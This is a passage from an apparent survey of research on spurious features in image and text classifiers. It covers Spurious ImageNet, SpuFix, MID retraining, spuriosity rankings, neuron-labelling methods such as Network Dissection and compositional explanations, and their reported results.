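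The feeder is a harmful spurious feature because it can trigger the "hummingbird" class on its own. To show this, the researchers sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by the component's contribution. Among the top 625 that the robust network classified as "hummingbird", they found 77 that contained no hummingbird but that three ordinary networks also classified as "hummingbird". Many of the 77 showed red flowers. The generated picture also had features of red flowers, and hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate them. OpenImages contains few feeders, so the researchers collected more photographs of them from Flickr. Some of these showed bees on the feeder, and all four networks still classified them as "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

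In this kind of error, the network assigns a class to things that belong to no class in the data set. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal it, because the test set contains few or no feeders without hummingbirds. Other harmful features occur in two classes. For example, jets of water appear in images of both "fireboat" and "fountain", but more often with fireboats, and networks misclassify many fountains with a jet as fireboats. These errors do lower test accuracy, but the drop doesn't identify the cause.

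### Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues built a data set called Spurious ImageNet to measure how much any ImageNet classifier depends on such cues. They chose 100 of their spurious features, each from a different class, and for each feature collected 75 photographs that contain it but not the class object. Two people had to agree that each photograph met both conditions, and at least two of four networks had to predict the class.

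The score for each class is the area under the curve (AUC), computed from the probability that the classifier gives to the class. It equals the chance that a random ImageNet test image of the class receives a higher probability than a random image with only the spurious feature. A classifier that ignores the feature should score 1. At 0.5, the probability for "hummingbird" does not separate hummingbirds from feeders, and below 0.5 it is usually higher for the feeders. The robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.630 over the 100 classes and scored only 0.279 for "flagpole", where the spurious feature is a US flag without a pole.

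A high AUC can be misleading, because it only measures how reliably one set of images scores higher than the other. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", but it still classified more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill". Its confidence was only slightly higher for real quills. For "puck", the test images are a poor standard because the puck is often tiny or invisible in them, and the classifier evidently learned to recognise ice hockey players instead.

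The data set includes only images on which two of four particular networks made the mistake, so it doesn't show how often a feeder causes this mistake in classifiers generally. A smaller check, with photographs chosen without using any network, gives some idea. The researchers collected ten photographs each of feeders, canals with buildings (for "gondola") and US flags. The robust ResNet-50 predicted the associated class for six, eight and seven of them, respectively.

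### SpuFix

Because the logit is a sum of component contributions, one can remove a spurious component without retraining. SpuFix, a correction that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, subtracts the component's contribution whenever it is positive:

corrected logit = logit − sum over spurious components of max(contribution, 0)

In the two-neuron example, the photograph of a feeder among leaves has a logit of 27, of which the feeder component contributes 14, so SpuFix reduces the logit to 13. For the bird on a plain background, the component contributes −14, and SpuFix leaves the logit unchanged. The correction is partial because the feeder's average contribution remains in the fixed part of the logit.

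On the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost accuracy had come from the spurious features, for instance on "puck" images with no visible puck. The researchers used the same components to collect the images and to correct the network, which could exaggerate the improvement. The check with independently chosen photographs is more convincing. In that check, SpuFix reduced the errors from six to three for feeders, from eight to four for canals and from seven to none for flags.

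To transfer the correction to another network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's weighted activations that covaries most with the original component over the training images of the class. It then removes the positive contribution of that direction. This requires no new labels, but the gains are much smaller:

| Network | Training data | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
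| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 (a transformer) | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L (a transformer) | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.921 | 0.927 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. Some of the spurious features, including bird feeders and flags, have their own classes in it, so training on it penalizes a network for confusing them with hummingbirds and flagpoles. Further training on the 1,000 ordinary classes undoes part of the benefit. It lowered the mean AUC of one vision transformer, ViT-B, from 0.931 to 0.917.

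### Do components find more than single neurons?

The Salient ImageNet search of single neurons, which later covered all of ImageNet, found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, while the search of PCA components found 322 in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues give several reasons why these numbers are not comparable. Salient ImageNet counted any spurious feature on a majority vote, usually from heatmaps alone. The PCA search was limited to harmful features, so the generated picture also had to show the cue and both labellers had to agree. The two searches also used different networks, and Salient ImageNet examined five neurons per class while the PCA search examined ten components.

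The neuron search reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, but this count is also biased, because all 100 classes were chosen for spurious features that PCA had found.

The fairest comparison used the top five neurons and the top five components of the same network for all 1,000 classes. The researchers counted how often different neurons, or different components, had the same top images, and found up to 28 identical pairs per class for neurons and up to 10 for components. Greater variety sometimes revealed additional cues. For "groom", where four of the neurons were nearly interchangeable, three components showed the bride, the ceiling with its lights, and trees or bushes. For "English foxhound", two components detected a white fence that the neurons did not. These cases support the use of components, but image diversity is only an indirect measure of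 how many spurious features a method finds.

### Newer models on the same cues

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used Spurious ImageNet to test language models that accept images, counting how often each model wrongly answered yes when asked whether it saw the class object.

| Model | Cue present, object absent | Cue and object absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL | 9.5% | 1.2% |
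| Llama-3.2 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 12.5% | 2.1% |

These rates show that the cues still affect the models. They are rates of yes-or-no answers and can't be converted into an AUC, so they don't show whether the models do better or worse than the classifiers above. Warning the models in the prompt about the strongest cue for each class reduced the rates in the first column to 4.8%, 10.3% and 9.5%.

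A later version of the study added Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, and tested it on the same 100 classes with ordinary ImageNet photographs. The model wrongly reported the object in 18.8% of images with a strong cue and 1.9% of images without the cue. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 5.2% and 0.2%. For each class, GPT-4 proposed up to 32 cues, an object detector ranked the images by each cue, and Hosseini and colleagues reported the cue with the largest effect. This choice tends to exaggerate the gap, and they caution against comparing models by these numbers. All five models are small by 2026 standards.

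The procedure needs no access to neurons, and it also identified the bird feeder, which it ranked as the strongest cue for "bird" in LLaVA. However, it can find only cues that GPT-4 generates. Inspecting components can expose a cue that nobody has proposed.

### Learned directions in medical images

PCA needs no labels for a cue, but no component is guaranteed to match that cue. Someone who has examples of the cue can learn a direction for it instead. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) did this for visual artefacts in medical images and compared the learned directions with single neurons.

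They represented each artefact with a concept activation vector, a kind of direction first developed for a method called TCAV. To compute it, they took the highest activation of each channel in a layer and trained a linear classifier, a support vector machine, to separate images with the artefact from images without it. The direction *h* is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. Every other image then receives a score:

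bias score = sum over neurons *j* of (entry *j* of *h* × activation *j*)

High scores suggest that the artefact is present. A person can start from a few known examples, inspect the unlabelled images with the highest scores, correct the labels and train the direction again. The ranking also exposed gaps in existing labels. Among skin images with no ruler label and X-rays with no pacemaker label, the top-ranked images displayed contained the artefact.

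The comparison covered 25,331 skin images from ISIC2019, 10,662 images of the digestive tract from HyperKvasir, and 28,878 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Some of these images already contained artefacts, namely band-aids, rulers or pacemakers. Pahde and colleagues added three more, each to a fraction of the images in one class: a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, a timestamp, and extra brightness.

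They measured retrieval by average precision. Going down the ranking, one notes at each affected image what share of the images so far are affected, and then averages these shares. A value of 1 means that every affected image ranks above every clean one. For the single-neuron method, they used labelled validation images to choose the best neuron in the layer. The results for ResNet-50 on new images, after the third and fourth (last) blocks of layers, were as follows:

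| Artefact | Direction, block 3 | Best neuron, block 3 | Direction, block 4 | Best neuron, block 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Ruler | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Microscope circle | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Timestamp | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Pacemaker | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The full results cover 54 combinations of artefact and layer, from nine layers in three networks. The direction had higher average precision than the best neuron in 50 of them and tied with it in one. In the last layer of a vision transformer, the direction for band-aids scored 0.96 and the best neuron scored 0.08.

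A single neuron is itself a direction, with one entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so training could have produced the direction for the pacemaker neuron in block 4 but did not. A direction with thousands of adjustable entries can fit accidental features of its training examples, which probably explains why it sometimes does worse than a single neuron on new images. The other clear exception was the timestamp in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, an older network, where the best neuron scored 0.83 and the direction scored 0.43.

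The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice between neurons and directions. In VGG16, average precision for the pacemaker direction rose from 0.16 in the fourth convolutional layer to 0.87 in the tenth. Pahde and colleagues also measured area under the curve, which can be high even when retrieval is poor. The best pacemaker neuron in block 3 of ResNet-50 had an area of 0.94 but an average precision of only 0.20. When few images are affected, even a small share of the clean images can outnumber them near the top of the ranking.

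Both methods had labels for the artefact, so this comparison measures how well they retrieve a known cue, not whether they would discover an unknown one. Without labels, nobody would know which neuron was best. Good retrieval also does not show that the network uses the artefact. Separate evidence suggests that it does use the three added artefacts. Inserting the microscope circle into every test image lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 87% to 28%, and the timestamp and brightness artefacts also caused large drops.

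A learned direction may also capture features other than the artefact. For example, a melanoma detector's responses to lesion colour and skin tone may overlap. When Pahde and colleagues subtracted the microscope direction from VGG16's activations, accuracy on images with the circle rose from 25% to 58%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 85% to 42%. In ResNet-50, accuracy on clean images fell by only five percentage points. When they subtracted the direction only for images that met a condition, such as appearing to contain the artefact, VGG16's accuracy was 84% on clean images and 59% on images with the circle.

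## What middling and weak activations reveal

People who interpret a neuron or a direction usually start with its strongest examples. These can hide a spurious cue, because the images with the highest scores tend to contain everything that raises the score, core and spurious features alike. As an invented illustration, suppose a bird classifier computes its "waterbird" score as follows:

logit = 2 × core + 1 × spurious − 1.5

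Here "core" is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and "spurious" is 1 for a water background and 0 for land. The classifier predicts "waterbird" if the logit is above zero.

| Image | Core | Spurious | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

All four predictions are correct, so a search through the classifier's mistakes would not reveal that it uses water. The top images, waterbirds on water, don't reveal it either, because a classifier that ignored the background would probably have similar ones. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water, so six picked at random would all be on water about 73% of the time.

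Bird type and background are mismatched only in images that score near zero, with waterbirds on land slightly above and landbirds on water slightly below. This clustering is a sign that the background affects the score. If the classifier ignored the background, these birds would be scattered among the others of their type.

### Squares on the left

O'Mahony and colleagues looked for this pattern in their mildly biased dSprites network, whose training data had more squares on the left. They ranked images by the logit for "square" and displayed six from the top of the ranking and six random ones from around the point where the logit changes sign.

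The top six were large squares of similar size, and their positions did not reflect the bias. Of the six near zero, three were non-square shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. Someone who saw only the top six might have suspected that the network relied on size, but would have had no reason to suspect position.

The images that score near zero fit the illustration, but the top images do not. Under its formula, the highest-scoring squares would be on the left. Adding size to the formula would not change this, since large squares on the left would still score higher than large squares elsewhere. Perhaps position affects the score mainly when the shape is hard to recognise, which a simple sum cannot express.

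Six images per panel is also very little evidence. If position had no influence, three non-squares would all be in the left third about once in 27 samples. But the same pattern appeared in networks trained with a stronger bias, where the position cue lowered accuracy on unbiased images.

### MID: retraining on images near zero

O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan based a correction method on this observation. They call it MID, for "Modifying with logit Intercept Data", and it has four steps:

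1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. For each class, rank the training images by logit and keep those near zero.
3. Remove images with doubtful labels, and cluster the rest by their penultimate-layer activations. A person then inspects the clusters and judges whether the images in each are genuinely hard to classify.
4. Retrain only the last layer, using images from clusters that the network should have found easy.

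According to the paper, images with activations just above zero are more likely to belong to the class but lack its usual cue, while those just below zero are more likely to have the cue but belong to another class. These are the two middle rows of the table above.

For CelebA, the researchers kept the 2,000 images nearest zero for each class, which came to 3,839 different images. These made up 2.4% of the training set but included 55% of the network's errors on it. They then asked BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, whether each person was blond. BLIP's answer differed from the label for 1,679 images, which left 2,160.

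They sorted these into three clusters and looked at 50 images from each. One contained photographs with strange lighting or other oddities, and another contained women with hair between blond and brown. The third contained people who were clearly blond but had short hair, large chins or other features associated with men. Only the third cluster suggested a spurious feature, so they used it for retraining.

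Most images near zero therefore fell there for other reasons, such as a wrong label or an ambiguous hair colour. Narrowing the search still helped, since no cluster revealed the gender cue when the researchers clustered the whole training set.

The table compares MID with standard training and with GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters all the training images to guess the groups. None of the three requires group labels.

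| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 68.4% | 98.1% | 47.8% | 95.4% |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | 95.7% | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| MID | 87.8% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 90.9% |

MID improved worst-group accuracy by 19.4 points on Waterbirds and 37.7 on CelebA, but lowered mean accuracy by 0.8 and 4.5 points respectively. Blond men are so rare in CelebA's training data that their improvement adds only about 0.3 points to the weighted mean, so the other groups must have lost almost five points on average.

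These results show that the selected images are useful for retraining, but they are weaker evidence that mid-range activations have special value. A logit near zero often means that the network is unsure, and other methods find such images without looking at logits. JTT ("Just Train Twice"), for example, gives extra weight to images with high loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. The comparison is slightly unfair to MID because JTT uses group labels in the validation data to choose its settings, but it is still unclear how much of MID's success comes from the logits and how much from picking difficult images.

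Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary logit value to examine in a network with several classes, because the class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit would leave all predictions unchanged, but different images would then have logits of zero.

These experiments also leave largely untested whether the method can discover an unknown cue. A person had to recognise the pattern in the third cluster, and the researchers already knew that gender was the spurious feature in CelebA. All the activations came from output neurons, whose meaning the class labels define. O'Mahony and colleagues leave mid-range activations in hidden layers to future work.

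### Ranking a class by its spurious neurons

A class's logit mixes the effects of all its features. If someone has already found a neuron that responds to the spurious one, they can rank images by that neuron instead. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, did this for the 357 ImageNet classes in which the extended Salient ImageNet search had found at least one spurious neuron. They gave each image the following score:

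spuriosity = average over the class's spurious neurons of (activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

For example, suppose the water neuron has a mean activation of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on images of otters. An image of an otter in a river with an activation of 2.0 scores +2, and an image of an otter on a rock with an activation of 0.2 scores −1.6. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents a neuron with generally large activations from dominating the average.

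The lowest-ranked images are natural counterexamples because they show the class without its usual cue. Wang and colleagues measured the "spurious gap", the difference in accuracy between the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images of each class. All 89 models were less accurate on the low-ranked images, by between 10 and 30 percentage points.

Some models did better on the low-ranked images than their accuracy on the high-ranked ones would predict. These included versions of CLIP (a model trained on captioned images) that were used without further training. Adversarially trained models did worse than predicted.

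The variance of the gap was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. Models also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. The researchers conclude that the training data influences the bias far more than the training method does. This is plausible, but nearly all the models were trained on ImageNet, so the experiment could not directly test the effect of changing the data.

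Although models did better on average when the cue was present, they did worse in 15.7% of the classes. For "car wheel", a spurious neuron responds to the car's metal body, and accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-ranked images. These images often show most of a car, so models classify them as some type of car. This kind of confusion is a common risk, since 63.8% of the spurious features were core features of another class.

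Labels are also part of the problem, because ImageNet gives each image one label even if it shows several objects. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of high-ranked validation images contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of low-ranked ones. Many of the answers counted as errors on high-ranked images may therefore be reasonable.

An ordinary positive gap can also have more than one cause. An otter on land may be harder to recognise because the water is missing, or because photographs taken on land tend to show otters in unusual poses. Singla and Feizi's noise test isolates the cue better, but the ranking has the advantage of using unaltered photographs.

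The low-ranked images can also help correct models. Wang and colleagues retrained the last layers of five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each class. This narrowed the gap by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, and lowered validation accuracy by one to three points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap.

### What the bottom of the ranking adds

The images that activate a neuron least can clarify what it responds to. The researchers fitted a new last layer to the neurons of a robust ImageNet network to classify hair colour in CelebA. Some of the neurons that mattered for this task focused on faces instead of hair. For the neurons they displayed, the most activating images showed people who appeared to be of one race, and the least activating images showed people of another. This suggested a link between brown skin and the label "brown hair", whereas the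 known spurious feature in CelebA is gender.

Comparing the images that activate the neuron most and least suggests that it responds to skin colour, which a heatmap over a face could not have revealed on its own. However, the comparison rests on a few images, and the two sets could differ in other ways.

The ranking still depends on the top images, because workers had to recognise a neuron as spurious from its five strongest examples before anyone could use it to sort the class. Any cue the workers missed is therefore left out of the ranking.

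*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by ranking images without neuron labels. The method assumes that images with more spurious cues are easier to learn. During training, it records when the network's probability for an image's correct label passes a threshold, then drops that image from training. With the easiest images gone, the network has to learn the next easiest cue. The earlier the network learns an image, the higher Sebra ranks its spuriousness.

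The test of the ranking used two data sets, each with two known cues, and the images were ordered by which cues agreed with the label. Kendall's tau measured how closely the ranking matched this order. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Ranking method | UrbanCars | CelebA smiles (age and gender) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of learning in standard training | 0.12 | 0.14 |
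| Spuriosity rankings | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Sebra | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Kappiyath and colleagues suggest that spuriosity rankings did worse because a background has several features, such as sky, terrain and lighting, and different neurons respond to each. The few neurons that people inspect may respond to only some of these features. Checking more neurons could improve the ranking but would take more human work.

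Sebra does not identify the cue, so a person must still compare early and late images to find out what distinguishes them. Late images may also simply be mislabeled or blurry.

### How much do weak activations matter in hidden layers?

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a hidden neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set each neuron of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much this changed the accuracy and loss on each validation image. Then they ranked the images by the neuron's original activation and calculated what share of the total change came from the top-ranked images.

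| Images with the highest activations | Share of effect, all neurons | Share of effect, last block of layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 15 images (0.03%) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 100 images (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Strong activations have a larger effect per image. In the last block, the top 100 images have about ten times the effect expected from their number alone. But an explanation based on 15 or 100 images still leaves out nearly all of the neuron's total effect.

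The measure adds up the sizes of all changes, whether they help or harm the network. Thousands of tiny changes can therefore add up to more than a few large ones, so weak activations can account for a large share of the total without determining many predictions.

### Explaining five ranges of activation

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) studied what hidden neurons respond to at each level of activation. Their method requires images in which annotators have outlined every object and labeled it with a concept. Earlier methods of this kind took the places where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5% and searched for the concept, or logical formula of concepts, that best matched them. La Rosa and colleagues split all the non-zero activations into five ranges and found a separate formula for each.

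They scored a formula by the overlap between two regions, the area where the neuron's activation falls within the range and the area that the formula describes:

score = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

A formula can combine up to three concepts with "or", "and" and "and not". Testing the candidate formulas for one neuron used to take more than an hour. The researchers cut this to less than two minutes by estimating scores in advance to rule out most formulas.

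In ResNet-18, the weakest range had the highest average score, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest. But the weakest range's formulas were mostly lists of colours, such as "black or blue or grey", that fit almost any image, so the high score doesn't show that weak activations are easier to explain. The researchers then ran the method on untrained networks and got the same sort of formula for every range. They concluded that these formulas are default answers for activations with no specific meaning, and called such ranges unspecialised. Comparing against untrained networks guards against an illusion like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where even random directions seemed meaningful.

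Where the unspecialised ranges lie depends on whether the layer ends with a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero.

| Activation range | Unspecialised in ResNet-18 (with ReLU) | Unspecialised in DenseNet-161 (without ReLU) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% |

Activations near zero are uninformative in both networks. They fall at the bottom of the range in layers with a ReLU and in the middle in layers without one. DenseNet's strongly negative activations usually had a specific formula, so the lowest-activating images are worth inspecting in layers without a ReLU.

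O'Mahony and colleagues' advice to look near zero applies to output neurons but not to hidden ones. A logit near zero can result from large contributions that cancel out, as when a water background raises the "waterbird" logit and the bird's shape lowers it. A hidden neuron with an activation near zero adds almost nothing to the next layer's sums. In a hidden layer with a ReLU, the places to look for overlooked cues are the moderate activations, well above zero but below the maximum.

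La Rosa and colleagues found that moderate activations often correspond to more general concepts than the strongest ones do. A neuron may respond weakly to buildings or sky and strongly to a particular object, and the weak activations tend to occur around the object that causes the strong ones. They call this progressive specialisation. The finding is useful in searching for spurious features because an object's surroundings are a common source of them.

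Like top examples, the overlap shows only a correlation. If planes are usually in the sky, the overlap may not distinguish a neuron that responds to planes from one that responds to planes in the sky.

Some neurons respond to unrelated things at different activation levels. One neuron's formulas included windmills in one range, closets in another and amusement parks in a third. Earlier researchers had judged 31% of neurons to respond to unrelated concepts at their highest activations. When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons across all five ranges, the figure rose to about 85%. They warn that these judgements are subjective. Some increase was also inevitable, because a neuron counted as responding to related concepts only if the formulas for all its ranges were related.

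Top examples alone would therefore give an incomplete picture of most neurons. The additional concepts may not be spurious, though, and La Rosa and colleagues did not measure whether any of them changed a class prediction.

### One formula for the whole range

Five formulas with three concepts each are a lot to read for a single neuron. Oikarinen and Weng propose a weighted sum instead:

predicted activation = sum over concepts of (weight × probability that the concept is in the image)

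The probabilities come from the data set's labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The method fits the weights to the neuron's activations, strong and weak, on all the images in a training sample. It adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would barely improve the prediction.

Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Older methods described only the snow. If a network used such a neuron as evidence for a breed of dog, a snowy slope with no dog would activate it more than a dog on grass would, and could add more to the logit for the breed. The core feature would then appear among the weaker activations, and the spurious one among the strongest. The example does not include neuron 136's weights, so it does not show whether that neuron has this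 effect.

Another neuron, number 140, responded to birds throughout its activation range, with different types of bird at different levels. Weak activations can therefore also confirm the meaning that the strong ones suggest.

To test the explanations, Oikarinen and Weng used them to predict neurons' activations on new images. On ResNet-50, the predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.38 on average when SigLIP supplied the concepts, compared with 0.19 for the best of three methods that describe only strong activations. They used a second version of SigLIP to determine which concepts the new images contained, which may have favoured explanations from the first. The advantage remained when they used a model from a different family for this step.

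A harder test replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the network's loss changes. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means the explanation is no better than always using the neuron's average activation. The weighted sums scored 0.07 and the best older method scored 0.02. So even explanations fitted to the full range of activations miss most of what a neuron contributes to the output. A list of concepts with no suspicious entries is therefore not evidence that the neuron ignores spurious cues.

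The paper also argues that a weighted sum is about as complete as La Rosa and colleagues' five formulas and much simpler. This is plausible for neuron 136, where a large weight on snow and a smaller one on dogs describe both activation levels. But the score tables don't include the five-formula method, so they can't show which method is more accurate.

### Later work

La Rosa and colleagues' search for formulas keeps only the most promising candidates at each step, so it can miss the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces it with a search that is guaranteed to find the formula with the greatest overlap. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model to outline concepts, so people no longer have to annotate them. In one range of a scene classifier's activations, the overlap averaged 0.179 with the model's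 outlines and 0.177 with human ones.

The second change matters more for unknown cues, because a method that relies on annotated images can't name a hospital tag if the annotators had no label for it.

Sparse autoencoders represent a network's activations with a small number of active units called features. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that the most interpretable features stayed interpretable even in their weakest examples. The interpretability of other features fell more steeply as activations weakened.

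*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar decline in a news classifier. One feature's strongest examples were about nuclear weapons, and its weaker ones were about international conflict more broadly. Someone who labeled it "nuclear weapons" from its top examples would not expect it to be active in a story about sending troops to Afghanistan. Another feature responded most to the Space Shuttle, but only some of its weaker examples were related to spacecraft.

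## Labelling neurons automatically and searching the labels for unexpected concepts

A person who judges neurons by their images has to look at every neuron. With automatic labelling, a program gives each neuron a short description, such as "water" or "bird feeder". A person can then search the labels of the neurons that matter for a class and pick out those that don't fit. For example, a neuron labelled "bird feeder" with a large weight towards "hummingbird" would stand out even in a list of thousands. The search depends on accurate labels and some way of deciding which concepts belong to the class.

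### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested how well each neuron outlined a single concept in images. For comparison, they assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. A program added colour labels, bringing the total to 1,197 concepts.

The method first finds the activation that a neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions. It then scales the neuron's activation map up to the size of the image, and everything above the threshold forms the active region. For each concept it computes the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap score that La Rosa and colleagues later applied to five ranges of activation: the pixels in both the active region and the concept, divided by the pixels in at least one of them. Both counts add up pixels from many images.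 The neuron's label is the concept with the highest IoU, provided that the score is above 0.04. Here is an invented example with an active region of 1,000 pixels:

| Concept | Pixels showing the concept | Pixels in both | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird feeder | 600 | 300 | 300 / 1,300 = 0.23 |
| Bird | 500 | 100 | 100 / 1,400 = 0.07 |
| Leaves | 9,000 | 600 | 600 / 9,400 = 0.06 |

The label is "bird feeder", although leaves fill 60% of the active region. The score is higher for concepts about as large as the active region, which is small by construction. A concept that covers more than about 12.5% of the image area could hardly reach 0.04, even if the neuron responded to nothing else. Large backgrounds, which are a common kind of spurious feature, therefore tend to score low.

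If nobody had marked bird feeders, the same neuron would get the label "bird", and in a hummingbird classifier it would be mistaken for a core feature. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only as well as the underlying data set. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) states that Broden includes only labels with at least ten samples, so rare cues are especially likely to be missing.

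To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 highlighted image patches per neuron and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The neurons came from AlexNet, an early image network, and people had already found them interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The program labelled one neuron "crosswalk", while a person had described it as "horizontal lines". Someone searching the labels for spurious features would overlook this neuron, because "crosswalk" looks reasonable for a street scene.

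The researchers also tested whether single neurons match concepts better than random combinations of neurons do. They replaced the 256 neurons of one layer with random combinations that preserved all the information, and the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Bolukbasi and colleagues, by contrast, found that random directions in BERT seemed as meaningful as neurons. The two studies used different networks and different tests. People can find some pattern in almost any set of similar sentences, whereas a match with a fixed list of outlined concepts is less likely to occur by chance.

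### Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

A single concept is often too crude a label for a neuron. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) uses logical formulas as labels instead, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then extends each of these with every other concept, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats until the formulas reach a chosen length.

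In a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, Network Dissection labelled one neuron "bullring". A longer formula for the same neuron listed pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds but excluded football fields. The mean IoU over all 512 neurons in the layer rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, so even the long formulas miss much of what the neurons do.

The method also works on text. Mu and Andreas applied it to a network trained on 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts were the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech, each recorded separately for premise and hypothesis, plus four levels of word overlap between the sentences. They computed IoU over sentence pairs instead of pixels and treated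 a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero.

Many neurons in the penultimate layer turned out to follow simple word cues:

| Neuron | Active mainly when | Raises the score for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | the hypothesis contains a verb such as "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping" | contradiction |
| 870 | the premise contains "man" and the hypothesis does not | contradiction |
| 99 | the sentences share more than 75% of their words | entailment |
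| 39 | the hypothesis contains "nobody" | contradiction |

Such words predict the answer in the training data because of how people wrote the sentences. "Sleeping" and "nobody" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction. Deciding which concepts are legitimate is easy here, since no single word can determine whether one sentence follows from another.

Mu and Andreas then measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated each neuron. The better a short formula described a neuron, the lower this accuracy was, with a correlation of −0.60. In the scene classifier the correlation was positive, at 0.31. The researchers attribute the difference to the concepts available for the labels. Broden mostly contains things that help to identify a scene, while the word list contains almost only shortcuts. Whether a clear label is a good sign therefore depends on the vocabulary.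 The negative correlation doesn't show that the well-described neurons caused the errors, because sentence pairs with a particular word may be harder for other reasons.

Mu and Andreas found stronger evidence by using the formulas to write "copy-paste" adversarial examples by hand. One premise described three women preparing a meal in a kitchen, and the network correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows from it. When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct answer was "neutral", but the network predicted "contradiction", as one would expect from the formula for neuron 39.

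The same approach worked on images. A neuron for water that isn't blue contributed to the class "swimming hole", and when the researchers coloured the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". Several other networks trained on the same scenes made this mistake too, which suggests a bias in the data. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", but only in the network under study. In these cases a label led to a working test of a cue, but we can't tell from individual examples how often that would happen.

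Mu and Andreas warn that neither the presence nor the absence of a formula proves whether a network relies on a concept.

### Labels in ordinary language

Later methods reduce the dependence on annotated images. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to estimate how well each image matches each concept, so nobody has to outline anything, but a person must still supply the list of concepts. Describe-and-Dissect, from Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, needs no list. It has three steps:

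1. Collect the images that activate a neuron most, including crops around the most active regions.
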